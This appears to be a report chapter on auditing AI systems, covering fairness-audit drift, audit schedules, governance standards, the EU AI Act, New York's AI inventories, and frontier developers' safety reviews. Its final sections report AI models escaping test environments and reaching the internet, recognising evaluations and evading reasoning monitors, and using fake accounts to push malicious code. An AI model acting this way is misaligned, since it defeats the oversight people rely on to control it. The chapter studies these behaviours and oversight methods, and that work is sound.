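In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how reliable a fairness audit of such models is. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder had one of 36 names, indicating sex and origin, and one of six universities. Three were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries. Each model judged all 216 resulting profiles 25 times, making 5,400 decisions per run.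 Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with five extra pitches in the last round, for a total of 248,400 decisions.

Three of the four models in the first round were no longer available in the same way a year later. Their suppliers had retired two, and the hosting platform had withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still offered under the same version name, but its pattern of biases had changed. It gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. An advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared.

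The evidence is weaker for GPT-4.1 than for the retired models. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). But no single change passed a stricter test that accounts for the small number of names and the nine comparisons. The 2025 records also don't show which model answered. Retired models are a simpler case because an audit of a retired model can't describe its replacement.

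Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs with the original pitch. The general conclusion that these models favour elite graduates therefore held for a year, although the exact figures for a particular model did not. Facchini claims only that this preference is easy to measure, not that it is unfair.

A bias can also move to a different part of the decision. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave elite graduates €30,435 more than the others, and its 2026 successor gave them only €9,403 more. But the gap in how often the two groups got any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor who repeated only the check on amounts would have reported a big improvement.

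Suppliers may give little warning of changes to their models. Facchini read the policies of six companies and found promised notice periods of up to six months, though Google promised none for its standard models. In the two cases that allowed a comparison, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice where their policies said six. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in its online list of changes, which a customer's auditor might not read.

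Facchini's study shows that an audit can be out of date after a year. But Facchini studied only one task and formed most of the hypotheses after seeing the first two rounds of data, so the study doesn't establish how long audits of hiring or medical tools stay accurate.

### How often to audit

An organisation can audit on a fixed schedule, run automatic checks all the time, or audit whenever something changes. Each approach has a different blind spot:

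| Approach | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Problems that take interviews, documents and new tests to uncover | Changes soon after the audit |
| Continuous checks | Quick changes in whatever the checks measure | Problems for which nobody has built a check |
| Audit after a change | Effects of a new model, supplier or use | Changes that nobody announces or notices |

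If a supplier replaces a model on a random day, a company that audits once a year will rely on an outdated result for six months on average. If the company runs the same 1,000 invented applicants through the tool every week, it will detect the change in three or four days on average, provided the change affects the applicants' results. A weekly test like this takes little work once someone has built it, whereas AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 hours and tested no models.

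The company first has to run the test several times on the same day to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Facchini repeated each model's run only once. Between September and October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations under the same version name. Without more repeats, Facchini couldn't say whether that was a real change or normal variation. A test that uses a fixed set of applicants also can't detect a change in who applies, so the company still needs a drift measure such as the population stability index.

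For audits triggered by change, Facchini recommends using a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, recording which model answered each request, and auditing again after a retirement notice or redirect. The auditor should also keep the exact wording of the test, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a different result comes from a change in the model or in the questions. A company could add its own triggers, such as retraining, use for a new kind of job, or a sudden rise in complaints. These audits can be small: after a change of model, the auditor might repeat the main tests and the retests of past findings without interviewing everyone again.

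The best schedule probably combines weekly tests for unannounced changes, a short audit after each known change, and a full audit once a year for high-risk systems. No study cited here compares these schedules directly, so this recommendation rests on each schedule missing different problems, not on measured results. The yearly audit should also examine the weekly tests. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that the field was moving so quickly that the previous year's metrics were no longer good enough, and that several systems had gone out of use before anyone could audit them again.

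## Who is responsible: reporting lines, standards and legal duties

A weekly test that detects a changed model is useful only if somebody has to act on the result. Many large organisations divide that duty using the three lines model, which the IIA published in its current form in 2020. The first line is the people who build or use the system and are therefore responsible for managing its risks, such as the data scientists and recruiters for a hiring tool. The second line is specialists such as risk managers and privacy officers, who set rules, monitor whether the first line follows them, and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

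A risk manager's test of a hiring tool could count as an internal audit in the broad sense used so far, because the risk manager didn't build or run the tool. But risk managers answer to the chief executive, who can suppress an unwelcome result, while the head of internal audit can take it directly to the board.

### One alarm, from the dashboard to the board

On the scorecard for a hiring tool, the alarm level for wrong rejections was 8% in a monthly check of 400. Suppose the March check finds 38 wrong rejections, or 9.5%. A sensible company might respond like this:

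| When | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Data team | Sends the alert to the head of recruitment, who owns the indicator, and to the AI risk manager |
| By day 2 | Head of recruitment | Stops automatic rejections for the affected jobs and has people re-check the past month's |
| By day 5 | AI risk manager | Repeats the calculation, looks for the same fault in other jobs, and briefs the chief risk officer |
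| By day 10 | Chief risk officer | Decides whether and how the tool can restart, and informs the chief executive and the chair of the audit committee |
| Next meeting | Audit committee | Asks why the fault arose and whether the company should keep the tool |
| Within three months | Internal audit | Checks that the stop really happened, re-tests the repair and reports to the audit committee |

The alert goes to two people at once so that the head of recruitment can't sit on it.

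People well below board level must be able to stop the tool. If it rejects 6,000 people a month and 9.5% of those rejections are wrong, it wrongly rejects 570 people a month. A board that meets every three months is on average six weeks from its next meeting, and by then the tool will have wrongly rejected about 855 more people. In this company, the head of recruitment, the AI risk manager and the chief risk officer can each stop the tool alone, but only the chief risk officer can restart it. An unnecessary stop takes up some of the recruiters' time, but that is less serious than people missing out on jobs because the tool was stopped too late.

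Internal auditors shouldn't decide whether to switch off an AI tool, because they would later have to judge their own decision. But management can agree in advance to suspend the tool if the auditors report a "critical" finding. If executives accept a risk that the head of internal audit considers too high, the IIA's standards require the head of internal audit to raise it with the board.

Boards also need figures they can understand. *AI governance auditing explained* (2026), by Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, suggests tracking error rates, overrides, appeals and the time taken to fix problems. It says a separate AI committee would give the subject proper attention, but could separate AI from other risks, and few directors know enough to sit on one. For now, Wolters Kluwer prefers to have the existing audit or risk committee oversee AI.

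### How banks check their models

Banks separated the people who build models from the people who check them long before most companies thought about auditing AI. One group might build a model that predicts loan defaults. Validators then test it, normally before the bank first uses it, and later compare its predictions with actual defaults. Internal auditors check whether the validators are doing their job properly.

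US regulators issued guidance on model risk management in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get the model changed. A skilled validator with a separate manager still can't provide effective challenge if the loans department can ignore the results. The guidance also separates validation from internal audit. Auditors generally evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, rather than repeating the validators' tests.

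In other ways, the new guidance is less demanding. The 2011 version called for banks to review every model at least once a year, while the new one lets the timing vary with the model and its use. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe.

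The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional model that predicts defaults but not a customer-service chatbot built on a language model. Each bank has to work out suitable controls for such a chatbot. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these newer kinds.

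The regulators based the revision on 15 years of supervision and on feedback from banks. That experience is useful, but it can't show how much validation improves models because it doesn't include a comparison of similar models with and without validation.

### Auditors who depend on the company they audit

Internal auditors have better access than outsiders, but the company pays them and decides whether anyone else sees what they find. An auditor who reports that the company's best-selling tool discriminates may risk losing a bonus or a promotion. Some auditors also hope to move to another department later, which gives them a reason not to annoy its managers.

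The IIA's current standards, which took effect in January 2025, are meant to protect auditors from this pressure. Under them, the board approves the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, has a say in that person's pay, and can meet them without executives present. Auditors may not assess work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Outside assessors review the whole audit department at least every five years.

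These safeguards protect auditors from managers, but they don't make auditors independent of the company. Directors share executives' interest in avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity, so applicants whom a biased model has rejected may never learn about the bias. Verma and colleagues add that organisations carry out internal audits in different ways, which also makes the audits hard for outsiders to trust.

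Companies sometimes try to control what their internal critics publish. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, co-wrote the five-stage audit framework with Raji and others. In late 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru left in the dispute that followed. Google said she had resigned, and she said she had been fired. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules on moving company files. An employer has the same kind of power over an internal auditor's report, although neither researcher was working as an auditor and the paper wasn't an audit.

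Engineers may be more candid with a colleague whose report will stay inside the company, so secrecy may make an internal audit more informative. But that doesn't give an applicant or a regulator much reason to believe a company that says its audit went well.

One partial remedy is to let an outsider repeat some of the internal audits, with a contractual right to publish the results. Say the internal auditors carry out 50 audits a year and soften the findings of five. If the outsider repeats 10 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the softened audits is

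$$1 - \frac{\binom{45}{10}}{\binom{50}{10}} \approx 69\%$$

The outsider would still have to notice the difference, which requires nearly the same access as the internal auditors had.

### What the voluntary standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to control its AI. Clause 9, on evaluating performance, requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, and when to measure and analyse the results. It must also keep records as evidence.

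The same clause requires internal audits at planned intervals. They must establish whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own rules, and whether staff have put it into practice effectively. For each audit, the organisation defines the criteria and scope, picks auditors who can be objective, and reports the results to the relevant managers. Top management must then review the system, and the next clause requires the organisation to correct whatever doesn't conform.

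The standard lets the organisation choose its own numerical targets. A company could set a target of no more than 20% wrong rejections, measure the rate every month, and act whenever it rose above 20%. That could satisfy the measurement clause, although one wrong rejection in five is terrible. The risk assessment should expose such a bad target, but the company does that assessment too.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more detail about what to measure. The 2023 version has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Measure, organisations choose metrics for their most significant risks and evaluate properties such as reliability, safety, privacy and fairness. They also monitor systems in use and give users a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors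 or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system.

Under Measure, organisations should also document the risks that they can't or won't measure. For a hiring tool, these might include the risk that suitable people never apply. A board that reads this list alongside the scorecard is less likely to assume that good figures cover every risk. The framework is voluntary, though, and sets no pass marks for accuracy or fairness.

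The IIA's AI Auditing Framework, updated in 2024, is a guide for internal auditors that applies the three lines model to AI. It covers the board's oversight, management's controls and the auditors' own role. It starts with finding out where the organisation uses AI, which is sensible given that AstraZeneca's auditors had no complete inventory. Like the NIST framework, it gives guidance on what to examine but doesn't define how well a system must perform.

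### What a certificate attests

A company can hire a certification body to carry out a commissioned audit against ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier examines documents, interviews staff and samples records. If the company passes, the certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter yearly checks in between.

The certificate means that the company's management system met the standard's requirements within a stated scope, not that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or lawful. A certifier could confirm that a company measures its hiring tool's impact ratio each quarter and follows up on bad results, without judging whether the latest ratio is acceptable. If that scope covers only the company's document-search product, the certificate has no bearing on the hiring tool, even if the certification logo appears on the same web page as the tool. A customer who wants to know how the tool behaves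 should ask for its test results as well.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some of this into law for high-risk systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. (Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties.) The provider, normally the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, has the main duties. An employer that buys a hiring tool is a deployer and has fewer duties.

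Article 17 requires the provider to run a documented quality management system. The European Commission's *Article 17*, which includes the 2026 amendments, summarises its coverage as design, development, testing, risk management and data handling. The original wording, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires a procedure for managing changes to the system. Providers must set out which tests they will run before, during and after development, and how often, but the Act doesn't specify a frequency. According to *Article 17*, banks and other financial institutions can meet most of these requirements by following existing internal governance rules, but they still need the Act's procedures for risk management, post-market monitoring and reporting serious incidents.

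Post-market monitoring means following a system's performance after its sale. SpringLex's *Article 72* (2024) requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse relevant data throughout the system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies, so waiting for complaints wouldn't be enough. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. The maker of a hiring tool might need its clients to report how many recommendations recruiters overturned and how many rejected applicants appealed, and it would be wise to write that into its contracts.

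Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires testing procedures and a clear allocation of responsibility, but doesn't mention internal audit. Under Article 43, providers of employment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. A hiring tool can therefore lawfully reach the EU market without being examined by an internal audit department or an outside assessor. Verma and colleagues overstate both requirements when they write that the Act requires developers to establish an internal audit, and that outside bodies assess high-risk systems in areas such as employment.

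These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

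According to Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that will explain how to comply. One of them is a draft standard for quality management, prEN 18286. The law firm CMS explains that once the standard is final and cited in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow its mandatory parts will be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create that presumption by itself.

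### How common it is to audit AI

Surveys about "AI in internal audit" often measure how many auditors use AI, not how many audit it. In polls by Gartner, a research and advisory company that sells services to audit departments, 93% of audit leaders and auditors reported some use of AI. But only 15% said their department had formal uses that it ran routinely (Markovic, 2026, *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet*). Of 743 respondents, 60% used AI to draft findings, ratings or reports, and 30% used it in testing. An auditor who uses a chatbot to edit a report on travel expenses counts towards the 93%, even if the company has never audited an AI system.

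Of the 142 heads of internal audit Gartner polled in May 2026, 54% hadn't started to measure the value of their departments' own use of AI.

*AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions include assessments of AI in their audit plans. The summary of these results gives neither a sponsor nor a sample size, so it is hard to judge who had an interest in them or how representative they are. Planning an assessment also doesn't mean that it has happened or that anyone will test a model. AstraZeneca's audit would have counted as an AI assessment, although its auditors did not test any models.

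Both sources describe only organisations that have internal auditors. Many smaller companies that use AI have none, so probably well below 77% of all organisations that use AI audit their systems.

### New York City's list of its own AI

An audit plan can cover only the systems somebody knows about. In 2023, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an external audit of how New York City governed AI, which sampled four agencies. None had a formal policy for tracking the purpose or results of its AI tools, according to City & State (2023), and only the Administration for Children's Services kept detailed records. The Department of Buildings said it didn't use AI itself, but it let approved private inspectors use AI when examining building facades.

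A 2021 law requires New York City agencies to report their "algorithmic tools" every year. A tool must be reported if it uses AI or similar data analysis, helps to make or carry out policy decisions, and has a material effect on the public. Each agency decides which of its tools qualify. At a city council hearing in October 2024, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked Alex Foard of the city's Office of Technology and Innovation what the office could do to check that the reports were complete. Foard said that agencies certify their own compliance "and so we accept that certification", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). Gutiérrez pointed out that the Department of Buildings had reported no tools, and Foard agreed to revisit the matter.

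In the list for 2025, the department again reported no tools. It may still have complied with the law, because software that a private inspector uses may not meet the city's definition. But a zero could mean that an agency has no AI, read the definition narrowly, or didn't look very hard. According to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), 58 agencies took part; 19 reported a total of 86 tools and 39 reported none.

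A detailed entry, by contrast, gives an auditor a starting point. The Administration for Children's Services lists a model that helps select about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 child-protection investigations a year for extra review. The entry describes the training and test data and records that staff retrained the model, partly because of drift. An auditor could ask how well the new version performs and whether it selects the right cases.

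In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, DiNapoli's office found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reports. The city still had no finished requirements for approving AI tools, checking the quality of their data or monitoring them for accuracy and bias. Its risk assessments were "consultative or voluntary", according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). An agency could therefore decide whether a tool appeared on the list and whether anyone assessed its risks. In the terms of the bank guidance, the technology office had expertise but lacked the standing to make agencies change anything.

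The city replied that its latest list contained a record number of tools. The total rose 56% in a year, from 55 to 86, but the rise could reflect better reporting, more use of AI, or both. The total doesn't measure what share of the city's tools is still missing from the list. Laws passed in 2025 also require the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. The city had budgeted for six posts, but by early September it had announced nothing further about the office's work.

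New York State's separate list has the same problem. Zou (2026) found in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that only 13 of about 100 state agencies reported any AI that could directly affect the public. The list omitted the facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used since 2010 to detect fraud. State contract records showed that the State Police and the homeland security department both used Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats, but the list included only the homeland security department's use. Agencies may ask to withhold tools from the list for privacy or safety reasons, so some omissions may be deliberate and permitted.

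The city could check its own list against contract records. It could start with a random 10 of the 39 agencies that reported no tools, search their contracts and interview their staff. If three of the 10 had tools they should have reported, the best estimate for all 39 would be about 12 agencies. With such a small sample, the true number could be much lower or higher, but the city would have an estimate that didn't come from the agencies.

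## How developers of the most capable models check their own safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and the few other developers of the most capable models (frontier developers) know which models they run, whereas New York's agencies can't say how much AI they have. But the harms frontier developers fear most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, have not yet happened on a catastrophic scale, so past incident rates are of little use. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a true risk of up to 26% per release, and waiting for more data would mean risking a catastrophe.

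Frontier developers therefore rely on indirect evidence. Capability tests measure whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as break into a computer network. A risk report combines those results with other evidence and rates the danger. A safety case, which goes further, is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

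### An argument in place of a track record

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't cause a given harm, isn't inclined to, or would be stopped by safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three grounds in its section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. One of the section's eight numbered claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, given Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its work on adversarially designed training, and its tests of the current models.

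Anthropic also assesses what would happen if this were wrong. It considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does. The argument that this worst scenario won't lead to catastrophe therefore depends heavily on the claim that it won't arise.

A simplified version of the reasoning is a product of three probabilities:

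$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(M) \times P(H \mid M) \times P(F \mid M, H)$$

Here $M$ means that the model is severely misaligned, $H$ that it can hide this from its testers, and $F$ that the safeguards then fail. With invented values of 5%, 10% and 20%, the risk is 0.1%. But the 20% has to be the failure rate against a misaligned model that is good at hiding. Suppose the company measured it accurately, but on ordinary models, and the safeguards would fail 80% of the time against such a model. The risk would then be 0.4%, four times the estimate.

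### Schuett's case for internal audit

Somebody has to check such an argument before a company acts on it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team to tell the board whether the company's risk management works. This team would be the third line in the three lines model. "Internal audit" has a narrower meaning here than in the report so far, and a safety researcher who tests a colleague's model would not be part of the team.

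Schuett argues that these models are hard to govern because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, a model can spread quickly, and a released model is difficult to stop from doing harm. The risks are also hard to assess, and developers did not seem to follow the best practices of other industries. An internal audit team could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and give whistleblowers someone to approach. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but these studies concern ordinary companies.

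The proposal has three caveats: audits slow people down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. The last may be the hardest to fix, since few people understand both auditing and frontier models. Schuett calls internal audit an "obvious first step" that might not be enough.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, it raised its past risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who tested the filters every quarter would have had at least three chances to find the problem.

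No frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function when Schuett wrote, and there is little public evidence that any has since created one for AI risk. Some arrangements come close. Anthropic published Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) with a review by two other employees, which is an internal audit in the loose sense. The August 2026 report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is hardly independent. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of its parent foundation's board oversees safety decisions. But directors can only question the information they are given, and Schuett's proposal is meant to give them their own source of evidence.

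*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses the choices companies face about what auditors examine beyond the models themselves, how much technical information they see, whether they are employees or outsiders, and how often they audit.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, are more sceptical. They argue that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", which is similar to audit washing, and that even outside audits need credible standards. They also doubt that auditors can foresee enough of what models could do. Until early 2023, language models that only produced text seemed unable to carry out projects with many steps. Programs such as AutoGPT then changed this by connecting several copies of a model, a possibility that internal audits of the models' existing uses had not tested. Manheim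 and colleagues propose an independent board to keep standards up to date, and audits of both how companies develop models and the finished product. Their case rests largely on comparisons with aviation, nuclear power, finance and medicines, so it is better evidence that internal audit is incomplete than that it is useless.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

The best public evidence on the quality of risk reports comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose. METR doesn't see itself as an auditor, as Schuett notes, but its reviews of Anthropic are closest to commissioned audits because the two agreed on terms. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months but for outside review only "in certain circumstances", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

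Three METR staff members, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the August report's argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their work "relatively lightweight". They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and did no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

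Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and to training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

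This agreement depends on the models' capabilities staying limited, and the evidence that they are limited is weakening. The August report raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, it kept the rating for automated AI research at "low" but with less confidence, partly because the models had saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests. If a model solves 48 of 50 tasks, a far more capable successor can solve only two more, so the test can no longer show that a capability is missing. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

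An earlier review shows that a correct conclusion can rest on poor evidence. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, relying partly on a staff survey about using its model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's size, wording and answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, which would improve the reporting but not necessarily the models.

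METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk was low, but warned that the tests could miss some misaligned reasoning. METR has accepted the overall rating in all four reviews and criticised or qualified the case for it each time. Nobody can check Anthropic's or METR's judgement against the true risk, because it can't be observed, whereas an auditor of a hiring tool can at least re-check some rejections.

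Access has improved since the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff members would get nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, plus company hardware and desks, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis. The new terms still let Anthropic withhold evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up competitors. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement.

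Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other companies could copy methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and readers could tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones. On this view, an internal audit that compares a company's practice with its written policy would be premature if the policy has no sound scientific basis.

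### OpenAI's pause and its new reviews

In July 2026, an OpenAI research model broke out of its isolated test environment and entered systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI tightened its controls, but on 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection. It described the resulting system on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which 日本時事新聞 summarises in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

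An OpenAI model now passes through research, use by staff and release to the public. Before each wider stage, a safety review must assess the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet depend on the model to behave well. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so safety depends more on the model's behaviour, filters and monitoring. For public release of its most capable models, OpenAI adds tests by outsiders.

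One new indicator is the time needed to stop a model. OpenAI can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. In the September incident, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. A fast stop doesn't help while people are still deciding whether to order it, so a better indicator would measure the whole time from the first forbidden action to the stop. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which should remove most of the delay in such cases.

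OpenAI's safety cases are at an earlier stage than its reviews. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour. It sets out early guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A less rigorous written argument can still be useful because it gives reviewers specific claims to challenge.

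Outside researchers who reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, and the company then extended the monitoring's coverage. OpenAI also investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and lets any employee propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree about publishing, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The same group may check decisions about moving a model to the next stage, so it could end up deciding whether to publicise a failure of something it had approved.

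### When a model recognises a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model knows that it is a test. Let $r$ be the share of tests a model recognises, $p$ its rate of bad behaviour when it believes the situation is real, and $q$ the rate when it recognises a test:

$$\text{measured rate} = (1-r)\,p + r\,q$$

Suppose a model and its successor both misbehave in 2% of situations they take to be real, and never in tests they recognise. If the first model recognises half the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If the successor recognises 90% of them, its measured rate is 0.2%. The scorecard shows a fivefold improvement, even though the two models misbehave equally often in real use.

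OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, are hard to interpret because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI reported that the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in a review, OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The workplace result could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

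In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, and Anthropic and the institute have a similar disagreement about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation was the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's August report also lists as one limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

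Evaluators can report results separately for tests that a model showed no sign of recognising. If that leaves 1,000 of 10,000 tests, a clean result counts as evidence from at most 1,000 tests, and possibly fewer, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI also replays records of real work by its coding agent, which models should find harder to distinguish from normal use. It also monitors models once staff are using them. Monitors catch cheating more easily when a model writes down its intention to cheat, but they become less effective if models learn to evade them. OpenAI therefore measures how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release.

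### What the law requires of frontier developers

Three sets of rules apply specifically to these developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Published in July 2025. The European Commission has had power to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025 and later amended. Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
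| Whom the main duties cover | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies as in California |
| Internal governance | Assign responsibility for managing, overseeing and checking the risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it; give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
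| Audit | Internal audit or an equivalent, plus outside evaluation in many cases | No audit duty, but developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in risk assessments | No audit duty |
| Regular reports | A safety framework and a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office | A public report with each new model, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | A public report with each new model |
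| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |

Of the three, the EU code comes closest to Schuett's proposal. It calls for signatories to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board or another independent body that risk management is adequate. But "equivalent" arrangements also count, so a company could argue that an existing committee is enough. California requires an anonymous reporting channel and regular reports to directors on the concerns staff raise, which covers another part of the proposal.

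The state laws depend largely on promises that developers write themselves. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes the promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic replaced firm commitments with softer ones in its safety policy to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but he offers no evidence that this was the motive.

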